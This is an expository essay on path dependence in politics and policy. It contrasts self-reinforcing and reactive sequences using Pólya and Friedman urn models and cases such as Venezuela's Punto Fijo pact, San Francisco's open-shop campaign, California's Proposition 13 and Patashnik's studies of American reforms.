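Each link in a six-link chain needs a probability of about 89 per cent for the chain to be more likely than not to reach its end. Few links in political history are that likely. Gallegos might have given the officers what they asked for in 1948, and Pérez Jiménez might have kept COPEI as an ally. A chain can therefore have been quite unlikely at the outset even if every step looks natural in hindsight. This supports the complaint, made by Haydu (2010) in *Reversals of fortune* and by other critics, that accounts of path dependence exaggerate how determined events are after the start.

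The calculation gives the probability of only one route to a pact, and there may be others. Suppose Venezuela had a 30 per cent chance of reaching a similar pact without this chain. If each link after Escalante's breakdown had a probability of 80 per cent, the total chance would be 0.26 plus 30 per cent of the remaining 0.74, or about 0.48. The breakdown would then have raised the chance of a pact from 0.30 to 0.48, which is still far from certain.

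An early event has more influence if it creates conditions that affect every later step, as the liberal reforms did in Mahoney's study of Central America. Governments in Guatemala and El Salvador undermined communal landholding and threatened the survival of small farmers, which left a deeply divided countryside and a militarised state. Costa Rica's reformers moved more slowly towards commercial farming and gave small and medium-sized farms a central place in it, and the state did not become militarised. In Honduras and Nicaragua, foreign intervention cut the reforms short. These differences in landholding and militarisation still mattered decades later, when military regimes took hold in El Salvador in 1948 and in Guatemala in 1954, while Costa Rica became a lasting democracy from 1949.

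The political scientist Deborah Yashar disagrees with Mahoney about when the outcome was decided. She argues that Guatemala and Costa Rica both came out of the liberal period with undemocratic regimes, and that the coalitions for and against social reform in the 1940s and 1950s sent them in different directions. Mahoney finds this fairly convincing for those two countries but tests it on the others. El Salvador's reform movement in the 1940s was moderate, more like Costa Rica's than Guatemala's, yet the country ended up under military rule. Moderate movements also challenged the dictators of Honduras and Nicaragua in 1944 but changed little.

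El Salvador gives good reason to think that the earlier reforms limited what later reformers could achieve, but it is only one country, and Mahoney does not claim that the reforms determined everything that followed. Mahoney thinks Guatemala and El Salvador would very probably have escaped such harsh rule if their states had not militarised heavily in the 1920s, even with the same divisions over land. On this view, an outcome that supposedly began with nineteenth-century land policy also required a development of the 1920s. Mahoney calls the explanation partial and probabilistic, which fits the evidence better than determinism does. Mahoney discusses the people and decisions that connected the reforms to the later regimes only briefly in the article, but covers them in a longer book, *The Legacies of Liberalism* (2001).

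The next response in a reactive sequence is usually easier to predict than the final outcome, and forecasts of the outcome should improve as the sequence advances. If a sequence has six links, each with an 80 per cent chance of following from the one before, the chance of reaching the end is 0.26 at the start and 0.64 once four links have occurred. Broad forecasts are also safer than precise ones. In 1946 an observer of Venezuela could reasonably have predicted that conservatives would resist AD, but hardly that their resistance would lead AD to share power with them twelve years later.

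Researchers have also applied the scheme to policy and to firms. Hanne Mawhinney used it in 2013 to study how Maryland developed its system of holding schools accountable for their results. In *Technological Trajectories and Path Dependence*, Araujo and Harrison used it to trace how the British chemical company ICI replaced its CFCs, chemicals used in aerosols and refrigerators. In 1974 the scientists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina proposed that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer. ICI looked for substitutes and had two candidates by 1980, but shelved them when scientific opinion moved towards the view that ozone rose and fell in a natural cycle.

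The discovery of the ozone hole in 1985 led ICI to reopen the research in March 1986. In September 1987 governments agreed the Montreal Protocol, which limited CFCs. American car makers then wanted a replacement for CFCs in air conditioning by 1992, and they favoured HFC-134a, one of the two chemicals ICI had shelved. ICI started building its first plant while its chemists were still developing the product.

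Until 1989 ICI had responded to events that had already happened, but that year it acted on what it expected to happen. Other firms were turning to HCFCs, which damage ozone less than CFCs, but ICI's managers decided against investing in new ones. Regulators had brought forward the limits on CFCs each time new evidence appeared, and the managers assumed they would do the same with HCFCs. The regulators did not, and many customers switched to HCFCs because these worked in their existing equipment. Rival producers meanwhile opened their own HFC-134a plants, and the price fell below ICI's forecasts. By the time ICI moved the sales it had expected by 2000 back to 2015, it had built HFC-134a plants in Britain, the United States and Japan.

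## How long does an early lead last in simple models of each kind?

In a real country it is hard to tell how much of an early lead's survival is due to feedback, because other causes are also at work. Oil money may have held Venezuela's pact together as much as the memory of 1948 did. Urn models isolate the feedback. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random from an urn, notes its colour, puts it back and adds more balls according to a fixed rule. Each draw represents an event, and the contents of the urn set the odds for the next one. Page suggests picturing a society that adds one institution at a time, with maroon balls for market-based institutions and brown balls for bureaucratic ones.

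Page's two basic urns both start with one maroon ball and one brown. Each draw adds a ball of the same colour in the Polya process and of the opposite colour in the balancing process. After three maroon draws, the Polya urn holds four maroon balls and one brown, so the next draw is maroon with probability 4/5. The balancing urn holds one maroon ball and four brown, so the probability is 1/5. The chance of starting with three maroon draws is 1/4 in the Polya process and 1/24 in the balancing process.

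The Polya process is a simple model of a self-reinforcing sequence, and the balancing process is one of a contest in which every step provokes a countermove. Page illustrates the balancing process with voters who want market solutions and voters who want bureaucratic ones, with each side's successes mobilizing the other. *Some exactly solvable models of urn process theory* (Flajolet, Dumas and Puyhaubert, 2006) describes the same process as an election campaign by candidates so bad that anyone who listens to one votes for the other.

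### How safe is the leader?

In the Polya process, the maroon share moves around at first and then settles at a level determined by chance. From a start of one ball of each colour, every final share is equally likely (Pemantle 2007, *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*). Two societies with the same start and the same rule could therefore end up with different shares of market institutions, one with 20 per cent and the other with 80 per cent. Pemantle notes that economists call this lock-in, but the word is a little strong for this urn, because brown balls go on turning up forever and only their frequency settles.

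An early lead in the Pólya process is fairly safe. *First Passage Properties of the Pólya Urn Process* (Antal, Ben-Naim and Krapivsky, 2010) gives the chance that the trailing colour ever draws level. When the leading colour has four balls and the other has one, the chance is 1/8. In a larger urn, the chance depends on the size of the lead relative to the square root of the total number of balls. By the paper's formulas, the trailing colour has about an 84 per cent chance of drawing level from 49 balls against 51, but only about 4 per cent from 40 against 60.

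In the balancing process, suppose a large urn is 60 per cent maroon. Most draws will be maroon, and each of them will add a brown ball, so the maroon share will fall until the colours are level. When the process starts with three maroon draws, brown then has 80 per cent of the urn, a lead of 60 percentage points. Fifteen draws later the average gap is about 3 points, whereas in the Polya process it would still be 60.

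### The next event and the long run

Page calls a process outcome-dependent if past events change the odds of the next one, and equilibrium-dependent if they change the long-run pattern. Both urns are outcome-dependent, but only the Polya urn is equilibrium-dependent.

In Page's example from early Stuart England, eligible men took turns in elected office. Knowing who had held a seat helped predict who would hold it next, but over the years each man held it about equally often. The settlement of the American West may have been similar. The gold strike near Sutter's Mill affected which regions were settled first, but people would probably have moved from Ohio to California without it. Jackson and Kollman (2012), in *Modeling, Measuring, and Distinguishing Path Dependence, Outcome Dependence, and Outcome Independence*, make the same distinction and reserve the term path dependence for processes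 in which early conditions continue to matter.

Page's own definition is stricter still, because it requires the order of events to matter, and in the Polya process it doesn't. Three maroon draws followed by a brown one have the same probability, 1/20, as a brown draw followed by three maroon ones, and both sequences leave the urn with the same contents. Page calls this "phat dependence", using an anagram of "path", so the standard model of path dependence is not path dependent in Page's sense. Order matters if early events gain weight as time passes. In one of Page's other urns, each draw keeps adding balls in later periods, and the first draw decides the colour of about half of all the balls added. An institution could work like this if organisations and routines kept growing around it.

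The ergodic theorem, a standard result about random processes, gives conditions under which early events cannot affect the long run:

- There is a finite number of possible situations, and the present situation is all anyone needs to know to work out the odds of what comes next.
- The rules never change, so the same situation always carries the same odds.
- It is possible to get from any situation to any other, even if the route is long and very unlikely.

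When all of these hold, the process has a single long-run pattern, whatever happened first. Page illustrates this with two parties that compete for office. The party in power has a 2/3 chance of keeping it in the next period, so a party that starts in office has a 56 per cent chance of being there after two periods and 52 per cent after three. Holding office helps a party keep it, but after four or five periods, knowing who governed first barely helps predict who governs.

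If an early event matters permanently, at least one of the theorem's conditions must therefore fail. The theorem doesn't apply to the Polya process because the urn keeps growing, so the number of possible situations is unlimited. In politics, it seems more likely that the rules change or that some situations can't be reversed. Page warns that irreversibility is hard to establish, because a researcher has to rule out every possible route back. Even the side of the road a country drives on can change, as Sweden's did from left to right in 1967.

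### When the contest is what lasts

Countermoves don't always erase the effect of an early event. Page's Balancing Polya process starts with one maroon, one red, one brown and one green ball. Drawing maroon adds a red ball, and drawing red adds a maroon one. Brown and green are paired in the same way.

After a first maroon draw, the chance of another maroon falls from 1/4 to 1/5, but the chance of drawing either maroon or red rises from 1/2 to 3/5. Counting maroon and red as one kind, and brown and green as another, gives an ordinary Polya process that began with two balls of each kind. The colours within each pair stay balanced, but the split between the pairs can settle anywhere, and there is about a one-in-five chance that one pair ends up with more than 80 per cent of all draws.

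Suppose that maroon and red are the two sides of a dispute about trade unions, and brown and green the two sides of a dispute about church schools. Each union law provokes a law against unions, so neither side gets far ahead. But each exchange also leaves more organisations and voters caring about unions, and the church dispute gets less attention. Argentina after 1955 looks something like this, since the struggle between Peronists and their opponents stayed at the centre of politics for years. In such cases the contest outlasts both the first arrangement and the direction of change.

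### Increasing returns without a lasting effect

In the Balancing Polya process, drawing a colour always makes it less likely on the next draw, so no colour has increasing returns. Early draws still affect the long-run balance between the pairs of colours. Lasting dependence on history therefore does not require increasing returns, which qualifies the central place Pierson gives them.

Increasing returns do not guarantee that an early lead will last. Page's Biased Polya process starts with one maroon ball and two brown. Drawing maroon adds one ball of each colour, which raises the chance of maroon from 1/3 to 2/5. Drawing brown adds only brown balls, two in the first period and more in each later one. Both colours have increasing returns, but brown's are so much stronger that the brown share always approaches 100 per cent, whichever colour is drawn first.

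Page thinks the car industry followed this pattern. Electric cars outsold petrol ones at first, and petrol, steam and electric cars all became cheaper and easier to use as they spread. But drivers could carry petrol in a can, while the little electricity available was in cities and most Americans lived in the country. Page guesses that if history were rerun a million times, the petrol engine would win almost every time.

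That guess depends on how strong the feedback was. Jiang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2016), in *On the Duration and Intensity of Competitions in Nonlinear Pólya Urn Processes*, studied urns in which one colour may be inherently better at attracting draws and the strength of feedback can vary. If feedback is no stronger than in the Pólya process, the better colour is certain to take the lead for good. If it is stronger, one colour gets every draw from some point on, and the worse colour has some chance of being that colour. With feedback that strong, electric cars might have won in some of Page's million reruns.

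Jiang and colleagues also measured how long a contest between two equal colours stays open, counting the draws up to the last tie. In the Polya process, the chance that another tie is still to come halves each time the number of draws grows about fourfold. If the odds instead depend on the square of the number of balls, so that a lead of four to one gives odds of sixteen to one, the chance halves each time the number of draws grows only about 1.6-fold. If the odds depend on the square root of the number of balls, or on something weaker, the two colours keep exchanging the lead forever. *Fixation of leadership in non-Markovian growth processes* (2024) gives the same threshold for a permanent leader as Jiang and colleagues, and the same threshold for a monopoly.

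Page traces much lasting dependence to the harm that one choice does to its rivals, as with American health insurance, and illustrates this with a small model of typewriter sales. Salespeople call at random on five people, offering either a QWERTY machine or one with another keyboard. If each sale only makes that keyboard more useful to everyone else, early sales bring in more buyers, but those buyers can still get the other machine, and eventually all five people own both. If each sale instead makes the other keyboard less useful, the outcome depends on the first sales. When the two keenest buyers both happen to take QWERTY first, a third person buys it too and nobody ever buys the rival. When they start with one of each, the rival ends up with two owners and QWERTY with one.

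An urn model can't separate these two effects, because adding a maroon ball always lowers the brown share. In politics, one can occur without the other. Land, public money and a president's political capital are limited, so a large project can shut out its alternatives for decades even if it never becomes more attractive itself.

### Both forces at once

A new law usually strengthens the people who gain from it and mobilises those who lose. Friedman's urn, introduced in 1949 by Bernard Friedman, models both effects. Each draw adds *a* balls of the same colour and *b* balls of the opposite colour. The model becomes a Polya urn when *b* is zero and a balancing urn when *a* is zero.

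For any *b* above zero, the shares return to one half, even when the urn gains 1,000 balls of the drawn colour for every ball of the other. Pemantle credits the general proof to the statistician David Freedman, who published it in 1965. In a large urn that is 80 per cent maroon, with *a* = 9 and *b* = 1, a hundred draws will bring up about 80 maroon balls and 20 brown. They add 80 × 9 + 20 × 1 = 740 maroon balls out of 1,000, or 74 per cent, so the maroon share falls. Any share above one half tends to fall in the same way.

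The pull weakens as the urn fills. If the urn holds *N* balls, the next draw reduces the gap between the shares, on average, by a fraction 2*b*/(*N* + *a* + *b*). After *n* draws the urn holds roughly (*a* + *b*)*n* balls, so the fraction is about 2*b*/((*a* + *b*)*n*). These reductions compound, so the gap falls roughly as *n*^(ρ−1), where ρ = (*a* − *b*)/(*a* + *b*). The table gives the number of draws needed to halve the gap, as a multiple of the draws so far.

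| Same colour added (*a*) | Opposite colour added (*b*) | ρ | Draws needed to halve the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | It never halves |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.998 | More than 10^150 times as many |
| 9 | 1 | 0.8 | 32 times as many |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 4 times as many |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 1.4 times as many |

With *a* = 9 and *b* = 1, an urn that starts with one ball of each colour is 83 per cent maroon after a first maroon draw. The maroon share then averages 73 per cent after ten draws, 65 per cent after a hundred, 59 per cent after a thousand and still 52 per cent after a million. With *a* = 3 and *b* = 1, the share is 67 per cent after a first maroon draw and averages 52 per cent after a hundred draws.

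Draws are events, so converting them into years requires an assumption about how often events happen. If they happen at a steady rate, the gap at year 10 will halve by year 40 when *a* = 3, but not until year 320 when *a* = 9. In both cases the first event has no effect on the final balance. But a historian who looked at the second society after a century would find most of the early lead intact, and would have little reason to care that it was temporary. With 1,000 balls to one, the balance still returns to one half, but too slowly to matter in practice.

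The formula describes the average, but new accidents keep happening. The early accidents matter more than the later ones if ρ is above one half, which means that *a* is more than three times *b*. Pemantle explains that early fluctuations then grow faster than the later noise. One colour leads forever, and its lead in balls keeps growing even while its lead in percentage terms disappears. With exactly three balls to one, later accidents outweigh the early ones and the lead keeps switching between the colours.

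Even occasional countermoves have this effect. In *Friedman vs. Pólya*, Alves and Rosales (2025) let chance decide whether a draw adds balls of the opposite colour, and proved that the shares still return to one half however rarely this happens. They simulated an urn in which only one draw in twenty, on average, added a ball of the opposite colour. Over 20 million draws, the results gathered around one half, but very slowly. By the same arithmetic as before, halving the gap in that urn takes about 1,400 times as many draws.

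In *A Formulation of Path Dependence with an Empirical Example*, Jackson and Kollman (2010) find a related condition for common statistical models of politics. The sequence of events can affect the final outcome only if a certain parameter reaches 1 at some point. This parameter measures how much of one period's value carries over into the next. For the average gap in a Polya urn, the equivalent figure is exactly 1. In Friedman's urn it rises towards 1 but always stays below it, which is why an early lead can last so long without being permanent.

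### What the urns leave out

Page uses these urns to clarify thinking and doesn't claim they are realistic. In most of them, every old draw keeps its full weight forever, but Page also describes a forgetting process, a Polya urn in which each added ball is removed after a fixed number of periods. This urn can hold only a limited number of balls, so the ergodic theorem applies and any early lead eventually disappears, even without a countermove. Political memories fade, but laws and organisations can outlive everyone who remembers why they exist, so neither kind of urn obviously fits politics.

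The colours are also fixed from the beginning. The balancing process models countermoves, which are only one kind of link in a reactive sequence. Newcomen responded to flooded mines with a new machine rather than with more or less mining, and an urn with two colours cannot represent that response.

Urn models do not include actors who plan ahead. A government that expects a backlash may take a smaller step or offer its opponents something, as AD did when it shared cabinet posts after 1958. That reduces *b*. Planning can also speed up a countermove, because opponents who expect a rival's advantage to grow have a reason to act while it is still small.

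People who hold power can change the rules, so a temporary lead can become permanent if it lasts long enough for them to do so. The urn models leave this out, because *a* and *b* stay the same however far ahead one colour gets. Suppose that after a hundred draws from the urn with *a* = 9 and *b* = 1, the leading side finds a way to stop all further countermoves. The urn then becomes a Polya urn, and the average share stays at 65 per cent instead of continuing to shrink.

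The most drastic change is to remove the opponent. In Page's cascade process, an urn holds one maroon ball and one brown. Somebody draws a ball and puts it back, repeating this until the same colour comes up three times in a row, which takes seven draws on average. The other ball then leaves the urn for good. The same removal rule would eventually end even a balancing process. When the colours are about level, three draws in a row match roughly a quarter of the time, so a run that eliminates one side is bound to come. Countermoves can keep restoring the balance only if the losers survive their bad runs. AD survived its ban in Venezuela because its members kept the party going in exile and underground.

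## Is the distinction sound, and how can a researcher tell the two apart?

Historians have to infer the type of feedback from events, whereas in an urn model the modeler chooses it before the first draw. Scholars disagree about whether self-reinforcing and reactive sequences should both be called path dependent, and about whether political change divides into these two types at all.

### What should count as path dependence?

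Pierson reserves the term "path dependence" for increasing returns to avoid what the political scientist Giovanni Sartori called concept stretching. People stretch a concept when they apply it to so many kinds of case that readers learn very little about any of them from it. For example, someone who has learned that path-dependent arrangements get harder to reverse might expect the Venezuelan government that took power in 1945 to have been safer by 1948, when officers overthrew it.

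In a footnote, Pierson accepts that researchers could instead follow Mahoney and divide a broad concept of path dependence into types, but he finds this more problematic because so many people use the term without defining it. He doubts that anyone can settle disputes over definitions, and mainly asks researchers to be clear and consistent.

The narrow definition excludes cases where early events plainly shaped the result. The Pact of Punto Fijo makes little sense without the coup ten years earlier, even though AD's single-party government never became hard to reverse. David, the economist whose typewriter story made increasing returns famous, uses a broader definition. His *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'* (2000) describes path dependence as a property of contingent, irreversible processes. Page's urn models show that history can matter permanently without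 increasing returns. Pierson's restriction is a sensible rule for using the term, but it doesn't cover every way the past matters. A researcher can follow his advice and still use Mahoney's types by naming the type each time.

A harder problem is that the two definitions overlap. Self-reinforcing sequences are defined by the direction of later steps, and reactive sequences by what causes them. When American firms copied one another's health insurance in the 1940s, each was responding to the others, so the spread of insurance fits both definitions. In practice, the types differ in whether a response extends the previous step or departs from it. This is often easy to judge for a single step but harder for a whole history, since most long histories contain both kinds of step.

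### Do policies mostly change by reaction?

Many public policy scholars describe long periods of stability that end when an outside shock upsets an entrenched arrangement. Howlett (2009), in *Process Sequencing Policy Dynamics*, calls such models homeostatic and compares them with two alternatives. What he calls path dependency combines random junctures with self-reinforcement, while process sequencing combines reactive sequences with embedded junctures, which are turning points that grow out of earlier events. He argues that process sequencing probably accounts for the large majority of policy change.

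Venezuela's market reforms of 1989 are an example of an embedded juncture. They shocked the public, but the economy had been in decline for a decade and the government was running out of money. Few governments start from nothing, and much legislation repairs or amends earlier legislation.

A claim about the majority of changes is biased toward reactive sequences, because they produce more changes to count. An institution that reproduces itself for sixty years gives a historian almost no changes to record, while a policy that provokes a new response every few years gives many. Howlett could therefore be right about most policy changes even if Pierson is right about most of the arrangements people live under at any one time.

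### Too open at the start, too closed afterwards

The political scientist Kathleen Thelen argued in 1999 that the typewriter story is a poor general guide to politics. She found it too contingent, because politicians rarely face a situation so open that a small accident can decide the outcome, and too deterministic, because in it the path only narrows after the accident. Firms that back a losing standard go out of business, but political losers usually stay, and they may wait for better conditions or work inside an institution for purposes its founders would have opposed.

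Thelen also doubts that arriving first protects an arrangement much. Swedish unions organised by the material their members worked with and German unions organised by skill both started early, but they withered because they had no means of reproducing themselves. So Thelen wants researchers to identify who keeps an arrangement going, and how. In Mexico the governing party, the PRI, held on to workers through patronage that reached down to individual jobs. In Brazil the state relied on harassment and repression. Economic crisis hurt the PRI badly because patronage needs money, while a system built on repression would presumably be more vulnerable to a split in the police or the army.

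Pierson has a fairly good reply to the second half of the complaint. Levi's tree climber can still change branches, and Thelen agrees that increasing returns have important applications in politics. The complaint is more damaging to Mahoney, who requires both a contingent start and a fairly deterministic sequence after it. Mahoney can answer that calling an event contingent doesn't mean anything could have happened. But his history of Central America seems to rely on less contingency than his definition requires. The sociologist Haydu points out that Mahoney's book describes gradual reform in Costa Rica as "extremely likely", given the country's weak landlords and weak army.

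Herman Schwartz (*Path Dependence*, working paper) criticizes how political scientists use increasing returns. There is good reason for doubt, because an army or a veto can hold an arrangement in place for decades while the arrangement's advantage over its rivals stays the same or shrinks. Pierson can reply that political authority generates more authority. That is often true, but counting every case of entrenched power as increasing returns stretches the concept in the way he warned about. It seems better to treat increasing returns as one mechanism of self-reinforcement among several, and to ask for separate evidence that the advantage grew.

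### San Francisco's employers change their minds

Haydu thinks the ideas of a contingent start and a locked-in path both make it harder to explain how a country or a city reverses direction. He proposes looking for a recurring problem and treating each period as a different attempt to solve it. Employers, for example, always have to get work out of the people they hire while limiting conflict.

Between the 1880s and the 1900s, most San Francisco employers solved this problem by bargaining with unions, which was unusual in the United States. Small manufacturers had allied with white craft workers against the Chinese. Many firms faced little competition from other cities, so they could afford union wages as long as their local rivals paid them too. From 1901 to 1911 a Union Labor Party controlled the city government, so employers could not count on the police to help break a strike.

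By the early 1920s the same city's employers had driven the unions out of strongholds such as metalworking and construction and imposed the open shop, under which firms hired without union agreements. The obvious turning point is 1916. That summer dockworkers struck in breach of their contract, and in July a bomb killed people at a parade supporting military preparedness. The Chamber of Commerce endorsed the open shop and led a successful campaign to restrict picketing.

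Haydu starts further back than the two unpredictable events, where a path-dependent account could start. The bargaining system had always relied on union officials to control their members, and wartime inflation and labour shortages made that much harder. Employers and unions had talked for years about "responsible" unionism, which gave employers a ready accusation when workers broke a contract. After the earthquake of 1906, business leaders had begun working together to plan a world's fair for 1915. In 1911, several of their organisations merged into a larger Chamber of Commerce, and the unions gave up running their own party. Frederick Koster, the Chamber's president in 1916, had taken part in earlier, unsuccessful open-shop campaigns and now had an organisation strong enough to win one.

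Part of this fits Mahoney's vocabulary. The world's fair and the decline of the labour party were separate sequences that met in 1916, which he would call a conjuncture. Haydu adds that somebody had to bring the two sequences together, and that the new employers' movement had begun to grow while the old system still worked. A researcher who looked only for responses to the unions would miss the fair, because the businessmen were not organising against anyone when they planned it.

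The weakness of Haydu's method is that a researcher can find a recurring problem in almost any history by describing the problem broadly enough. Employers in cities that never reversed course had the same problem, so it can't explain why San Francisco did. The explanation still depends on the strike, the bomb, the Chamber and the war. Haydu offers the method as a guide to where to look, and denies that it assumes people are free to change the outcome. A study of one city, which he chose because it reversed course, can show that the method is useful, but not that it works better than rival methods elsewhere.

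### More than two types

Falleti and Mahoney (2015), in *The comparative sequential method*, argue that historical researchers mostly compare sequences of events, even when they say they are comparing countries. They also divide non-reactive processes into those that reproduce themselves without growing, those that amplify themselves, and those that erode themselves over time.

The self-eroding type is useful because its result, an institution that weakens and perhaps disappears, looks much like the result of a successful countermove. A researcher who looks for the opponents who defeated a self-eroding institution may find nobody important.

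Falleti and Mahoney also distinguish sequences in which the order of events matters from those in which their speed matters. Sewell's work on the French Revolution has a good example of the first kind. When a crowd stormed the Bastille in July 1789 and paraded its commander's head through Paris, the National Assembly at first thought the news disastrous. After the king withdrew his troops, the Assembly began to describe the attack as a legitimate rising of the people. If the king had withdrawn the troops before the attack, the deputies would have had little reason to see the violence that way.

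Comparing a few countries gives weak evidence about such sequences, since the countries may have had the same events in a different order. Falleti and Mahoney therefore combine comparison with process tracing, which means examining the evidence for each link in the sequence within a single case.

### Four working tests

None of the following questions is enough on its own to tell a self-reinforcing sequence from a reactive one. If their answers differ for the same case, the case usually contains both kinds.

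| Question | Evidence to collect | Sign of self-reinforcement | Sign of a reactive sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the cost of reversal rise with time? | Repeal attempts at several dates, who would have lost, and how much | The cost keeps rising after adoption | The cost shows no steady rise, and change comes anyway |
| Who organises afterwards? | Founding dates, membership and spending of groups on every side | Beneficiaries gain strength faster than opponents | Opponents, or people with a new problem, gain strength and win changes |
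| How does each step refer to the last? | Minutes, speeches, court rulings, campaign leaflets | People treat it as a model to extend | People treat it as a wrong to undo or a problem to solve |
| What if one event had not happened? | Places that lacked the event, and rival plans ready at the time | An early step matters far more than a similar later one | Any necessary link matters, early or late |

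Researchers can't directly observe how hard an arrangement is to reverse. The best substitute is evidence of what concessions reformers thought they had to make, or which parts of the arrangement they didn't dare to touch. A legal obstacle such as a two-thirds rule doesn't count as growing difficulty, because it is as high on the first day as it is later.

Evidence about organisation is easier to find, but it has gaps. Groups that are waiting for better conditions may leave few records, and the losing side may be quiet out of patience, fear or agreement. Each group's starting date also matters, because Koster's Chamber looks like a countermove against the unions if the record begins in 1916 but like a committee for a world's fair if the record begins in 1907.

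Public references to earlier events need the most care, because people invent links. After the parade bombing, Koster told San Francisco that the lawlessness of the dock strike had "logically terminated" in the bomb. The courts convicted two labour activists, Thomas Mooney and Warren Billings, partly on false testimony, and historians still don't know who planted the bomb. The strike may have had nothing to do with it. But Koster's claim helped the Chamber win its campaign, so the link he drew affected later events even if it was false. A researcher has to establish separately whether one event caused the next and whether people acted as if it had.

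Researchers can test whether an event mattered by imagining the sequence without it, and the choice of event helps to tell the two types apart. If employer health insurance had not grown in one year of the 1950s, the system would probably have ended up much the same, but without the 1948 coup, Venezuela's parties would not have learned the lesson that led them to share power. *The Logic of Historical Explanation in the Social Sciences* uses the term *sequence elaboration* for a more formal version of this test, which judges a cause by its position in the sequence and by whether the surrounding links are necessary or sufficient.

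To know what would have happened otherwise, a researcher has to study the failed attempts at a reform as well as the successful one. The usual mistake is to examine only the successful one. Drawing on their research into voting rights for women and for Black men in America, Teele and Bateman argue in *A Development Perspective on Causality* that some factors that look minor at the final vote were crucial at earlier moments when reform might have happened, and kept the issue alive until it did.

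### Two readings of Proposition 13

In June 1978 California voters approved Proposition 13, which capped the property tax at 1 per cent of assessed value and limited increases in that value to 2 per cent a year until the property changed hands. Haydu, drawing on the work of the sociologist Isaac Martin, retells its history as an example of path dependence. Local assessors, who value property for tax, had long given homeowners customary allowances that kept taxes down while house prices soared. Reforms to modernise assessment removed the allowances, bills jumped, and homeowners protested.

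People around the country proposed remedies, some progressive and some conservative. The first major one to pass happened to be California's, which limited taxes but did little to share them more fairly. Republicans quickly took up tax relief, and Democrats saw how popular it was and adjusted their strategy. The progressive remedies lost ground.

If the researcher tracks the cap itself from 1978 onwards, it looks self-reinforcing. Suppose a family buys a house for $100,000 in 1978, its market value rises by 6 per cent a year, and its assessed value rises by the permitted 2 per cent. After ten years the cap saves the family $572 a year compared with a 1 per cent tax on the market value. After twenty years it saves $1,721, and after thirty $3,932. Ordinary inflation would account for some of that growth, but far from all of it. The family would therefore have had much more reason to fight repeal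 in 2008 than in 1988.

Across the state, the cost of reversal rises more slowly, because every sale resets the assessment. If owners sell at a steady rate, the total may eventually level off relative to house prices. Still, the beneficiaries organised. Howard Jarvis, who had led the campaign, founded a taxpayers' association that kept defending the cap after his death. In 2020 reformers proposed Proposition 15, which would have taxed most large commercial properties at market value. They left homes under the cap, presumably because they thought homeowners would otherwise defeat the measure, but it lost by 52 per cent to 48.

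A researcher can trace the conflict over local taxes from the 1960s, when a bribery scandal among assessors led California to require them to value all property at the same fraction of its market price. That ended the informal allowances, which led to the protests and then to Proposition 13. Property tax revenue fell by more than half within a year, so the state used its budget surplus to rescue counties and schools. Control over school money moved from local boards to the state capital. This gave school groups a reason to fight over the state budget, and in 1988 they won Proposition 98, which guaranteed schools a minimum level of funding. Almost every step responded to a problem that the previous one had created, and the conflict shifted from honest assessment to state spending on education.

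The start date also affects how contingent Proposition 13 looks. If the account begins in 1978, it looks as if a conservative measure happened to reach the voters at the right time. If it begins with the assessors, it includes angry homeowners, rising prices and several earlier campaigns, and the vote looks more like one of Howlett's embedded junctures. On the same day, Californians rejected Proposition 8, the legislature's alternative, which would have allowed a lower tax rate on owner-occupied homes than on businesses. So without Proposition 13, some relief for homeowners would very probably have passed, but businesses might not have shared in it.

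Third, a researcher can track the spread of tax limits to other states, where the evidence is mixed. Massachusetts voters approved a property tax limit in 1980, after a campaign that treated California as a model. But Tennessee had already limited the growth of state spending three months before California voted, so part of the movement did not depend on Proposition 13. If each victory had made the next one more likely, the effect should have been easiest to see in California, yet in June 1980 about 61 per cent of voters there rejected Jarvis's proposal to cut the state income tax roughly in half.

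Martin calls the result a permanent tax revolt, and "permanent" fits the cap and the Republican commitment to tax relief better than it fits the voters' mood. In 1980, predicting whether the cap would survive required knowing how much homeowners stood to lose from repeal, while predicting who would control school budgets ten years later required watching the schools, which had just lost much of their local money.

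## What has happened to large reforms after they were adopted?

Proposition 13 is well known partly because it survived, and anyone who studies only well-known reforms will mostly find survivors. Some researchers have therefore also followed reforms that failed, or counted thousands of programmes. Their findings depend a good deal on how they define failure, because a reform can become unpopular, face organised opposition or cease to be law, and each can happen without the others.

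### Six reforms with few friends

In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), the political scientist Eric Patashnik followed six American reforms long after Congress had passed them. He chose reforms that would benefit the general public but had no powerful group behind them. Steven Kelman, who ran federal purchasing policy in the 1990s when one of the six became law, describes this kind of reform as the hardest to achieve in *How to sustain reforms* (2008).

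Airline deregulation is the clearest success. Until 1978 the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly which routes and what they could charge. Congress ended these controls and closed the Board at the end of 1984. Airlines bought planes and built hubs to suit a competitive market, while Braniff, Eastern and Pan Am, which had grown under the old rules, went out of business. Each year of investment made deregulation harder to reverse, and some of the companies that might have campaigned for the old system no longer existed.

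The Tax Reform Act of 1986 cut the top rate of income tax from 50 to 28 per cent and paid for the cut by closing tax breaks. But the committees that write tax breaks and the lobbyists who ask for them were still there. By 1993 the top rate was 39.6 per cent, and Congress had resumed adding new breaks. Farm subsidy reform followed a similar course. A 1996 law replaced subsidies tied to crop prices with payments set in advance, which would shrink over seven years. When prices fell in 1998, Congress voted emergency aid, and in 2002 it brought back payments tied to prices.

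Kelman says the book's main finding is that reforms last best when they change institutions or the way officials make policy. Elaine Kamarck, who led the Clinton administration's programme to streamline government, adds in *Reinventing Reform* that leaders have often left office by the time a reform pays off. The reform may then have nobody to defend it unless it has created new supporters.

The Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act of 1988 created opponents. It limited what people on Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, had to pay for hospital and doctors' bills, and it added cover for drugs. But beneficiaries had to pay the whole cost, including a surtax of up to $800 a year on the better-off, many of whom already had similar cover from a former employer. The House passed the act by 328 votes to 72, and sixteen months later it voted 360 to 66 to repeal it.

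The Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act of 1988 was repealed after less than a year and a half. A few provisions survived, including one that still protects the savings of people whose husband or wife is in a nursing home. Congress expanded Medicare again in 2003, adding voluntary drug cover paid for mostly out of general taxation.

Patashnik's *Limiting policy backlash* (2019), which draws practical advice from cases like this, suggests making a programme more progressive only after it has become embedded. The 1988 act counts against that advice, since Medicare was then 23 years old and thoroughly embedded. But in 2003 Congress also decided to charge better-off people more for Medicare's insurance against doctors' bills. That charge took effect gradually, reached only a small share of beneficiaries at first, and has lasted.

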